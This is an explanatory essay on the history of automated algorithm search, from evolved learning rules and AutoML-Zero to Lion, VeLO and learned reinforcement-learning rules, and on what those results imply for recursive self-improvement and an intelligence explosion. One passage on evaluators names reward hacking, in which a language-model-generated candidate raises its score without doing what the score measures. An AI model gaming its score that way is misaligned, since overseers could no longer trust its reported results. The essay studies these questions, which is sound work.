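# What the record of automated algorithm search implies for recursive self-improvement

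## Automated algorithm search and the self-improvement loop

Automated algorithm search uses a computer program to look for new algorithms. The program proposes candidates, scores each by running it, and builds on the best. Since about 1990, researchers have applied it to the procedures that train neural networks, at first with simulated evolution, later with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and since 2023 with language models that write the candidates. This work is connected to the older idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements make it or its successor better at producing further improvements. If machines can find better ways to train machines, that might lead to this kind of self-improvement. More than thirty years of experiments should be evidence about whether it does, but people can easily read them in opposite ways, partly because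 they use "self-improvement" to mean several different things.

### How a search runs

A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, which together turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights. The network processes some examples, a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are, and calculus gives the gradient, which is how fast the error rises as each weight increases. An update rule turns the gradient into a change of the weights. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts the gradient g multiplied by a small constant, the learning rate. Adam, a very widely used hand-designed rule, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. The update rule is the core of a training algorithm and usually fits on a line or two, so it is convenient for a machine to search for.

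Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a search at Google. It went like this:

1. A small neural network, the controller, writes a formula by choosing from a menu: two inputs (g, say, and m, the running average of g), a function to apply to each, and an operation that combines the results. Up to four rounds of choosing give longer formulas.
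2. A worker machine uses the formula to train a tiny image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It tries seven learning rates briefly, keeps the best, and trains for five passes over the data.
3. The classifier's accuracy on 5,000 photographs held back from training becomes the formula's score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller so that it becomes likelier to write formulas like the ones that scored well.
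5. The controller writes more formulas, and so on, usually for less than a day on 100 processors.

The search space is the set of formulas that the menu allows, here between a million and a hundred billion rules depending on the settings. The evaluator is the procedure that produces the score. The tiny classifier is a proxy task, a quick-to-train stand-in for the large networks that people want to train. A trial took under ten minutes, so 100 workers can run roughly 14,000 in a day, which covers about 1.4% of the smallest search space and a negligible fraction of the largest.

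Many of the good formulas the search found contained the product sign(g) · sign(m), which is +1 when the current gradient points the same way as its recent average and −1 when it does not. Bello and colleagues named one such rule PowerSign. It multiplies the ordinary SGD step by e (about 2.7) when the two signs agree and divides it by e when they disagree. Another, AddSign, doubles the step when the signs agree and skips it when they disagree. A person can read these rules and see why they might work, although the search did not require them to be understandable.

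Here, an inner loop trains a classifier with a given rule, and an outer loop changes the rule. Nearly all algorithm search has this structure, and methods differ in how the outer loop proposes candidates. The controller learned which symbols tended to go with high scores. Blind search doesn't learn even these associations. It samples or mutates candidates at random, with no model of why a candidate works. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, used this approach to evolve whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. In language-model-guided search, a language model writes the candidate programs, usually after seeing earlier ones and their scores.

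### Improvement and recursive improvement

If a search produces a better image classifier, the result is only an improved artifact, one that sorts photographs more accurately. But suppose the search produces the update rule PowerSign, and engineers use it to train their next translation system. The search has then improved the method that trains a successor, which seems much closer to self-improvement. However, a translation system does not design update rules, so it may translate better than its predecessor and still contribute nothing to the search for the rule after PowerSign.

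The process is recursive in the strong sense only if an improvement makes the next one easier to get. This could happen in two ways. The new rule might train the network that proposes rules, such as a language model that writes update rules, so that better training yields better proposals. Or the new rule might reduce the compute each trial needs, so that the same processors can test more candidates. The second way could work even with blind search.

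In 2017, Bello and colleagues trained the controller with Adam in every experiment, so the update rules it discovered were never used to train it, and the outer loop worked the same way throughout. Training the controller with them probably would not have helped much, because most of the computation went into training the classifiers, and each classifier got five passes over the data no matter how good its update rule was.

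Several writers have drawn this distinction. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classed genetic algorithms as self-improving software, which he considered weaker than recursively self-improving software. He expected such programs to reach diminishing returns quickly, once they had found the easy gains. He reserved "recursive" for a system that "gets better at getting better", and in 2015 he knew of no working example. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They point out that agents can get steadily better while the improver never changes. By September 2026, Wu, Xu and colleagues could report in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that some systems do improve how they produce later updates, in limited settings, but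 have not yet shown reliable acceleration.

A further requirement is acceleration, which recursion does not guarantee. Yampolskiy supposes that a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, optimizes its own source and gains perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. This process is recursive, but it stalls because the faster compiler performs the same optimizations as the slower one, only sooner. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) expresses the general point as an equation. Ordinary progress is some function of time, y = F(t), whereas recursive progress follows dy/dt = F(y), so the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. Whether growth accelerates depends entirely on F, and if F is flat, growth is linear.

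*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware together, not just within one program, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI laboratories already look somewhat like this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude models write more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026, but it treats a system that could design its own successor as still to come.

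### Good's argument

The classic case for a runaway loop comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought this would lead to an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

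The version people quote came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Good expected this first machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

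The argument starts from a machine that already outdoes every human designer, so it doesn't apply directly to a controller arranging symbols on 100 processors. It also doesn't specify how large each improvement would be. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in its ability to design other intelligent systems. He thought this was the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack it. A 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and if gains kept halving, the total would never pass about 21%. Chalmers also remarked that the process need not, in principle, begin at human level if some lesser system could already produce a significantly better successor, which is what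 makes algorithm search relevant to the argument.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the issue as one of returns on reinvestment, using an analogy with nuclear chain reactions. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. His case for an intelligence "fizzle", with k below 1, is that most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy discoveries come early, so returns grow only with the logarithm of effort, and each tenfold increase in work yields the same improvement. With k slightly above 1, AI adds to growth of the kind the world economy already has. The case for k far above 1 is that an AI could reinvest its gains in its own basic algorithms, which humans have never been able to do with their brains. Algorithm search is one of the few areas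 where researchers can measure something like this return, by comparing search effort with the improvement in the algorithms found.

### What the loop needs

For a search to feed on itself, five things have to hold at once.

Automated search needs good proposals, but their quality is hard to judge because people choose the ingredients. The ingredients in the 2017 search included the running averages that Adam uses and even Adam's own update, and the researchers removed some ingredients and banned some combinations to keep the space manageable. It is therefore unclear how much of PowerSign the controller found and how much the researchers had already supplied. Experiments that start from simpler ingredients provide evidence on this, as do comparisons with a random search baseline, which samples candidates at random from the same space with the same budget. Tests of search guided by language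 models address the same question for a proposer with far more knowledge.

The loop also needs an evaluator that people can trust. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), whose survey of 1,250 papers is also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found that the evaluator is the bottleneck throughout, and that self-improvement works best where formal checks exist and worst where a system grades itself. Even an accurate score can mislead. Bello and colleagues noticed that replacing e in PowerSign with a larger number typically gave faster learning but a slightly worse final result, so a score taken after five passes would tend to favour the larger number. Independent retests of machine-found algorithms show how often scores mislead in this way. Experiments with language models add the problem of reward hacking, where a candidate raises the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to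 measure.

The compute required for each trial also limits automated search. Ten-minute trials on ordinary processors take little compute, but the architecture search that preceded this one at Google used 800 graphics processors for several weeks, and nobody can train a frontier model thousands of times to compare update rules. Measuring how much additional compute improves search results tests this link.

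Searches save compute by testing candidates on small proxy tasks, so the methods they find must also work at full scale. PowerSign's record is mixed. One variant raised accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, from 73.5% with the rule already in use to 73.9%, and plain PowerSign improved a Google translation model from 24.5 to 25.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On a small language-modelling task it did worse than Adam, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 64.8 against 63.3, though the researchers had chosen the settings by experimenting with Adam, which may have favoured Adam. Transfer tests are now plentiful, and some also measure whether a method's advantage grows or shrinks as training compute rises.

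The last requirement is inheritance, which means that the next system has to search with what the previous one found. Liu and colleagues insist that later generations must execute the revised procedure, since keeping a higher-scoring agent is not enough. They propose testing whether the revision helped by giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then comparing the gains that follow. Programs that rewrite their own search procedure are the natural subjects for this test. Observations inside AI laboratories are also relevant to inheritance, in the looser setting where people and models share the work.

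Some evidence concerns the whole self-improvement loop. Accounts of past progress address how much of deep learning's improvement came from automated search, and economic models address how strong the combined feedback must be to overcome the growing difficulty of making new discoveries.

### Three readings of the record

One can read the record as evidence against strong feedback. On this reading, decades of automated search, with growing budgets and direct access to the score, have mostly produced modest gains within search spaces that people defined. Yudkowsky's fizzle would look roughly like this while it was happening.

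The same history can also be read as early support for recursive self-improvement. Even crude methods with little built-in knowledge found usable algorithms, and the systems that propose candidate programs have since become much better. Chen and colleagues say that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems in which language models write the candidate programs, have discovered algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

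Alternatively, the record may be weak evidence either way. Good's argument was about a designer that understands machines, and most of these searches involved no understanding. Chalmers observed that evolution produced human intelligence without any forethought, and inferred that people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. By the same reasoning, slow progress under blind search would be a poor guide to what an AI system doing research could achieve.

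## Evolving learning algorithms from basic operations

Some searches have started from much less than the 2017 menu: sums and products of a few numbers or, in one case, programs with no instructions. Blind search can find a learning algorithm with this little help, although nearly everything it has found this way was already known.

### The first evolved learning rules

David Chalmers ran one of the earliest of these experiments, twenty years before he named the proportionality thesis. *The Evolution of Learning* (Chalmers, 1990) used single-layer networks, in which a few inputs each connect to one output through a weight. To change a weight, a learning rule could use four quantities: the input's activity a, the output o, the correct answer t and the current weight w. Each rule was a weighted sum of these four and their six pairwise products, so ten coefficients and an overall scale specified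 it. They fitted into 35 bits, which allows about 34 billion combinations.

Chalmers scored each rule by using it to train networks on 20 small classification tasks, starting from random weights and making ten passes over the examples. A score of 50% was chance level. He evolved a population of 40 rules for 1,000 generations. Better rules left more copies, pairs of rules swapped stretches of bits, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping.

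The best rules from ten runs averaged 92.3%. Two of the runs produced the delta rule, a standard method that changes each weight in proportion to a(t − o), the input times the error. Two more produced slight variants of it, one of which scored 98.3%, compared with 98.0% for the better of the two delta rules. Chalmers estimated that perhaps 20% of all runs produced the delta rule.

Chalmers knew beforehand that his encoding could express the delta rule. Backpropagation, which extends the delta rule to multilayer networks by passing the error backwards through the layers, would be much harder to evolve. He thought it would need either a highly complex encoding or a simple one "rigged in advance" to allow it. This choice has come up in some form in every later experiment.

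The number of tasks used during evolution also affected how well the rules generalized. Rules that evolved on one task scored 89.7% on it but 53% on new tasks, so they had little general ability to learn. With about ten tasks, the two scores were nearly equal.

Genetic programming evolves formulas whose length and form can vary, which makes the encoding less restrictive. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994), in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, applied it to neural networks and reported a rule that outperformed backpropagation on a given set of tasks. A bibliographer's note on the paper describes the rule as like backpropagation, but with the differential cubed. Radi and Poli, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that the search used the input, the error and the derivative of the neuron's response, exactly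 the ingredients needed to rebuild backpropagation. This makes the result less surprising. They add that the 1994 study tested its rule only on a very specific problem.

Radi and Poli searched for a rule to train multilayer networks whose neurons are either on or off. Backpropagation cannot train these networks because such neurons have no useful derivative. The search runs took ten days of processor time on average. The best rule learned XOR (answer 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) in all 20 attempts, needing 15.8 passes on average, against 25.9 for a fast variant of backpropagation on an equivalent ordinary network. The half of the rule that trained the output layer again contained the delta rule, while the half for the hidden layer was new. The test problems were tiny, and Radi and Poli left open whether the rule was general.

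### How AutoML-Zero works

All of these searches were given a network and looked for a way to adjust it. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google supplied no network, so their search had to find the model, its starting values and its training method together.

A candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and fills a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. Predict reads an example and writes a prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory. The evaluator alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on new examples to score the candidate.

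The instructions come from a list of 65 operations, which the researchers chose by imagining a school curriculum that stops before calculus. The list has arithmetic, trigonometry, matrix multiplication and random numbers, but no derivatives, so a program that learns by gradients has to compute them from simpler operations. The list still favors neural networks somewhat, because it includes an operation that takes the larger of two values and another that returns 1 for positive numbers, which supply the standard response function of a modern artificial neuron and its slope.

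The search usually starts with a population of 100 to 1,000 empty programs and repeats a short cycle:

1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Draw ten programs at random and pick the one with the best score.
3. Copy it.
4. Mutate the copy, nine times out of ten, and add it to the population.

The search removes the oldest programs first, so a lucky score cannot keep a program in the population for long. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, replaces all the instructions in one function with random ones, or changes a single argument, such as a constant or a memory address.

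Many mutations have no effect, for example when a new instruction writes to an address that nothing reads. To avoid scoring the same algorithm twice, the system trains each candidate for ten steps, records 20 predictions and turns them into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one in the cache, the system reuses the old score. This made the search four times faster, and stopping weak candidates early made it another five times faster. With small proxy tasks as well, each processor core handled 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second. The largest experiments ran on 10,000 cores for five days, which at those rates is 9 to 43 trillion candidates, including duplicates.

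This engineering greatly improved the results. In a reduced version of the experiment, basic evolution never beat a plain neural network in 30 runs. After the researchers added exchanges between machines, duplicate detection, a second set of images and early stopping, 53% of runs beat it.

### How rare good algorithms are

Real and colleagues measured the difficulty of the search space by sampling programs at random and counting how many had a lower error than a hand-designed reference. About one program in 10^7 did so on the easiest task, linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. For other easy tasks, the figure was as low as one in 10^12. A single core testing 10,000 programs per second would need about 17 minutes to find a successful one at the first rate and three years at the second.

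The researchers measured these figures in a restricted space, allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing each function at that solution's length. Good programs should be much rarer in the full space.

Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew with difficulty. In a blog post also called *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) report that it was up to tens of thousands of times as efficient. Evolution can keep a partial solution and add to it, whereas random search has to find a complete one at once. They write that evolution usually finds linear models with fixed weights first, then a flawed form of gradient descent, then a corrected one, then refinements. *Dynamical transitions in the evolution of learning algorithms by selection*, an earlier study, also found a regular sequence, in which structures that measured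 the error on a single example always appeared before structures that measured overall performance.

### The evolved backpropagation program

For a harder test, Real and colleagues generated data from "teacher" networks with two layers and random weights. Random search found no solution. When evolution had a single teacher to imitate, the winning program only stored that teacher's weights, much as Chalmers's rules had specialized on one task. With many teachers, up to 100, no fixed set of weights could match them all, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights. Here is that program with its variables renamed, where x is the input, y the correct answer, W the first layer of weights and u the second.

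| Function | Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | W = random values very near 0 | Starts the first layer |
| Setup | η = 4.1 | Sets the learning rate |
| Setup | u = random values near −0.033 | Starts the second layer |
| Predict | h = Wx | Computes a weighted sum for each hidden unit |
| Predict | r = max(0, h) | Switches off units with negative sums |
| Predict | p = r · u | Combines the units into a prediction |
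| Learn | g = 1 where h is positive, otherwise 0 | Marks the active units |
| Learn | e = y − p | Computes the error |
| Learn | s = ηe | Scales it by the learning rate |
| Learn | d = sg | Computes the change to the second layer |
| Learn | b = d × u, unit by unit | Passes the error back to each hidden unit |
| Learn | M = b times x, for every pair of entries | Computes the change to the first layer |
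| Learn | W = W + M | Updates the first layer |
| Learn | u = u + d | Updates the second layer |

The instruction that computes b correctly performs the central step of backpropagation, which is to assign each hidden unit a share of the error according to the weight that connects it to the output. The change to the second layer is only approximate. The exact gradient would multiply the scaled error by r, which measures how strongly each unit responded, but the program uses g, which indicates only whether it responded.

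It is an impressive program for random editing to produce, but the researchers had narrowed the search a great deal. Learn could use only eight operations, and the program uses each of them once. Predict had three operations available for its three lines. The search still had to find the right order, constants and memory addresses, but it did not have to discover which operations to use.

### Results with the wider menu

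The next experiments removed most of this help. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, and program length could vary. Each task was to distinguish two types of object in CIFAR-10 photographs, which were compressed from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting algorithm beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of object types that the search had not used.

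Real and colleagues then tested the best algorithm on full-size images. They used as much compute to tune the hand-designed baselines as they had used to discover and tune the evolved algorithm.

| Two-class task | Evolved algorithm | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
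| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The winning algorithm makes two noisy copies of the input, a = x + n and b = x − n, and predicts from aᵀWb, which multiplies pairs of input values together. It also rescales every gradient to the same length, and it makes its final predictions with the sum of all the values W took during training. Removing this summing step lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, more than twice the algorithm's lead over the reference neural network on CIFAR-10. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques, so part of the lead may come from known refinements that the plain reference network lacked.

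The search evolved different techniques when the tasks changed, even when it began from the two-layer network above. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added random noise inside the network, a known protection against overfitting, while none of the 30 control runs did. With little training time, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 control runs. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, which no control run did. The researchers could not explain why this helped.

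### What the search left to people

The search space excluded some important techniques. Programs handled one example at a time, so they could not express batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from a group of examples. They also could not express convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Programs had no loops, so the search would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

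People also had to make the evolved code usable. Some programs set the learning rate to the length of a vector because that length happened to be a good value for inputs of 16 numbers. It was no longer a good value for inputs of 3,072 numbers, and accuracy fell sharply. Automatic tuning could not fix this because the program contained no constant to tune. A researcher had to read the code, recognize the problem and replace the vector length with a constant.

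Interpreting the evolved algorithms took similar effort. Software stripped out instructions that had no effect. The researchers then looked for fragments that recurred across independent runs, deleted them to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler algorithms to see whether it rose.

### From the known to the new

AutoML-Zero is strong evidence that a search can find gradient-based learning without understanding calculus. Random edits and a score were enough, at least in a small search space, because partial solutions along the way already scored better than nothing. This doesn't establish that similar paths lead to methods nobody knows yet. Researchers who know the target can choose operations, program lengths and tasks that put it within reach, and can check that the search space contains it, but for an unknown target they have to guess. They may also recognize a familiar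 trick in tangled code more quickly than a new one, which could make the results look more like rediscovery than they are. Still, Real and Liang wrote, "We have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms."

The search was also not recursive, because the evolved programs classified photographs and had no influence on how the next mutation was chosen. Real and colleagues had deliberately dropped the goal of self-improving programs that earlier projects such as Eurisko had pursued.

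Several related searches have aimed to improve on known methods. Alber, Bello and colleagues (2018), in *Backprop Evolution*, evolved replacements for the equation that passes errors backwards. After 20 passes over CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, the best replacement reached 84.5% accuracy, against 77.1% for backpropagation. After 100 passes the gap had narrowed to 93.0% against 92.4%, and with momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, there was no gain. Scoring candidates after 100 passes during the search made little difference to these results.

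*Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) extended AutoML-Zero to a simulated four-legged robot. The evolved programs kept the robot walking after one leg suddenly failed, which two kinds of neural network could not learn to do. The search from simple operations clearly succeeded, but it produced a controller for a particular robot, which does not help to train other systems.

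The most practical result came from a search that started with an existing design instead of from nothing. In *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) looked for a better Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, using low-level operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Of random programs as long as a Transformer, 78% could not train for more than five minutes, so the researchers filled the initial population with copies of the Transformer itself. After about 25,000 candidates, the search found two simple changes that accounted for most of the gain. One squares the output of the response function max(0, h), and the other adds a small convolution to the attention mechanism. At 500 million parameters, the new model matched an established Transformer with 4.2 times less compute. Some later models use the squared function, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 language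 models. But the search changed only the architecture, not the training method.

No search that began from empty or random programs appears to have produced a training method in standard use by late 2026. Work on algorithm discovery has largely moved to language models. *RecRSI* (2026) describes a progression from searching over mathematical operations, as AutoML-Zero did, to having language models write programs. In a recent example, *MLEvolve* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write machine-learning programs for competition tasks. It allows at most 500 search steps per task, whereas AutoML-Zero searched through trillions of candidates, and its language model starts with published knowledge that AutoML-Zero had to rediscover.

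## Independent tests of machine-found optimizers and reinforcement learning rules

Three later searches produced training methods that other researchers could download and test. Lion is a short formula that an evolutionary search derived from an existing optimizer. VeLO and DiscoRL replace the formula with a neural network, VeLO for training in general and DiscoRL for reinforcement learning. All three came from Google and beat hand-designed methods in their developers' own experiments. Outside tests have mostly been less favourable, though DiscoRL dates only from 2025 and the tests of it are small.

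### How evolution turned AdamW into Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a replacement for AdamW, the version of Adam used to train most large models. AdamW adds weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The search used much the same evolutionary cycle as AutoML-Zero, but it started with a population of copies of AdamW. Each program received the weights, the gradient and the learning rate, could keep two extra quantities between steps, and could use 45 mathematical functions.

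Starting from a known optimizer helped a great deal. The best of more than two million randomly sampled programs was still much worse than AdamW on a low-compute proxy task. Evolution also beat a search that had four times the compute but could only adjust AdamW's constants, so evolution was doing more than tuning.

Each search ran for about three days on 100 of Google's TPU chips and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most duplicated earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed a training run. The searches took about 3,000 chip-days in total. The researchers then tried the promising programs on tasks 10 and 100 times larger, because proxy scores often kept rising after performance on larger tasks had started to fall.

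Even after software had removed its inactive lines, the winning program contained odd steps. It took the arcsine of the gradient and computed a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which just gives the number's sign. The researchers deleted the arcsine and one other function after finding that results were no worse without them. They also rewrote the division as a sign function and merged two running averages that amounted to one. The simplified program is Lion, shown here beside AdamW, whose minor corrections are omitted. For each weight w, g is the gradient, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay.

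| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past gradients | m ← 0.9m + 0.1g | m ← 0.99m + 0.01g, after the weight changes |
| Average of their squares | v ← 0.999v + 0.001g² | none |
| Direction | d = m / √v | d = sign(0.9m + 0.1g) |
| New weight | w ← w − η(d + λw) | w ← w − η(d + λw) |

AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. Lion uses only the sign, so apart from weight decay it moves every weight up or down by the same amount. It also stores one average per weight instead of AdamW's two. Sign-based updates go back to at least 1993, so the new part was using two different blends of the current gradient and the stored average, one to update the weights and one to update the average. With a single blend, a small image model reached 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for AdamW and 79.5% for Lion.

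In the developers' tests, Lion raised the accuracy of a larger image model from 75.5% to 77.4%, or from 80.1% to 80.8% when the training photographs were also randomly and strongly altered. On a huge private image collection, it matched AdamW with as little as a fifth of the compute. It was 1.5 to 2 times as fast on some smaller language-modelling tasks. But on language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, the researchers saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and their usual optimizer, although Lion's average scores on downstream tasks were slightly higher. Google used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

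Chen and colleagues also retested PowerSign and AddSign, the rules from the 2017 search. Both scored 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points lower than AdamW on two image models.

### Lion and Muon in tuned comparisons

New optimizers often look better than they are because researchers tune them more carefully than the existing optimizer they compare them with. Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Papers on several other optimizers claim a speedup of this size.

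They then compared eleven optimizers on language models, tuning each optimizer's settings one at a time until no further change helped. On models of up to 520 million parameters, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but it fell further behind as models grew. Using the same settings for both would have been unfair, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

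*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another broad comparison, recommends three alternatives to AdamW for use at scale, and Lion is not among them. Lion's sign update may still be a robust idea, because a separate evolutionary search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at sign-based updates, combined with Adam-style scaling.

The hand-designed optimizer Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, did better than Lion. AdamW and Lion treat every weight separately, whereas Muon works on a layer's whole matrix of weights. The running average of the layer's gradients is a matrix M that usually stretches inputs strongly in a few directions and barely at all in others. Muon replaces M with a matrix that stretches every direction about equally. If M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the stretch factors, Muon uses five rounds of matrix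 multiplication to compute an update close to UVᵀ. This discards the size of each stretch factor, somewhat as Lion discards the size of each entry.

In the Stanford tests, Muon and other matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models below 520 million parameters. No optimizer that treated weights separately averaged 1.2 times AdamW's speed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and the models it trained did no better on downstream tests. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of data. But that is a long extrapolation from small models, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large language model, used a variant of Muon.

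Human designers therefore found the faster optimizer in these years, but its gain also shrank with scale, so shrinking gains are not unique to machine-found methods. The Lion search probably could not have found anything like Muon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search lacked the functions needed for advanced second-order methods, and Shampoo, one of those methods, belongs to the line of work that led to Muon. A search with more functions might have done better, although adding them would have made good programs even rarer.

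### VeLO, a neural network that trains neural networks

A learned optimizer replaces the update formula with a small neural network. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) built the largest one. For each weight, a tiny network with two layers of four units takes in information about the weight's gradients and outputs the change to make. A larger network, with one copy for each weight matrix, sets the tiny network's weights during training. Its inputs include the current loss and how much of the training run remains, so the optimizer can make smaller changes near the end, as a human engineer would.

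To train VeLO, the researchers generated a wide variety of small machine-learning tasks and repeated this procedure:

1. Change VeLO's own parameters slightly at random.
2. Train a model on a task from start to finish with the changed version.
3. Record the model's final training loss.
4. Combine many such results to estimate which changes lower the final loss, and move VeLO's parameters that way.

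Every estimate requires complete training runs, so the method takes a lot of compute. It used between 1,000 and 4,000 chips for four weeks, or about 4,000 TPU-months. The tasks included training other learned optimizers, which is a small step towards recursion.

VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. A single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, on more than 85% of the tasks. The tasks were small and similar to those VeLO was trained on. Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO's performance declined on models above about 500 million parameters and in runs longer than 200,000 training steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer that processed a quarter as much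 data per step.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO against five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, checking which reached a target score within a time limit on four tasks from an industry benchmark. Adam reached all four targets for training performance, while VeLO reached one. VeLO also has a setting that needs tuning, because the user has to tell it how long training will last. When the stated length was 25% too short, VeLO reached one training target it had missed but missed the one it had reached.

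Rezk and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the large investment in VeLO, but on new examples VeLO reached three of the four targets, compared with two for NAdamW and one for Adam. They suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely, which can reduce overfitting. That may be right, but users mostly care about new examples, so their conclusion seems a little harsh. VeLO's failure on large models is a more serious problem, because the investment made sense only if people used the optimizer widely.

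### Cheaper learned optimizers

Since then, learned optimizers have come to take much less computation to train. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained one in 4.5 hours on a graphics processor, using four image-classification tasks with pictures only 8 pixels wide. On a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its training, the optimizer remained stable and outperformed AdamW and VeLO.

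The main change is that Celo2 learns only the direction of each update. A fixed formula sets the update's overall size, and the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, which VeLO was trained to set. The change probably explains much of the improved transfer, because step sizes that suit a tiny image classifier seldom suit a language model.

Celo2 also uses Muon's matrix step, and AdamW for some weights. On a language model with 124 million parameters, its best version ended with a loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. Wen and colleagues ignored differences below 0.003 when tuning, so this is effectively a tie. The two optimizers differ only in the input to the matrix step, which is a learned update in Celo2 and an ordinary average of gradients in Muon. The learned update seems to have added very little here.

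Two more recent projects support the same conclusion. The optimizers in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) also learn from tiny image tasks and transfer to models with hundreds of millions of parameters, but they have AdamW or Muon as a teacher during training. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer that took 0.87 GPU-hours to train. In runs of 250,000 updates, it kept an advantage over Adam on one small language model and roughly matched Adam on another. Finding good AdamW settings for a single image task took 7.52 GPU-hours, so a learned optimizer that takes this little compute to train could save compute overall by reducing tuning, even if it is no faster.

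### Discovered rules for reinforcement learning

Many hand-designed reinforcement learning rules have the agent learn a value function, which predicts its future reward. The agent corrects each prediction using the next one, which is called bootstrapping.

Evolving formulas, as the Lion search did, is harder in reinforcement learning. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that a single run of that search evaluated 30,000 functions, and that reinforcement learning usually adds a computationally demanding simulation to every evaluation. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained a neural network to act as the rule, determining both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. Training produced a rule with its own alternative to value functions and a form of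 bootstrapping. The rule was trained only in toy environments, yet agents that used it learned to play Atari video games with what the researchers called non-trivial performance.

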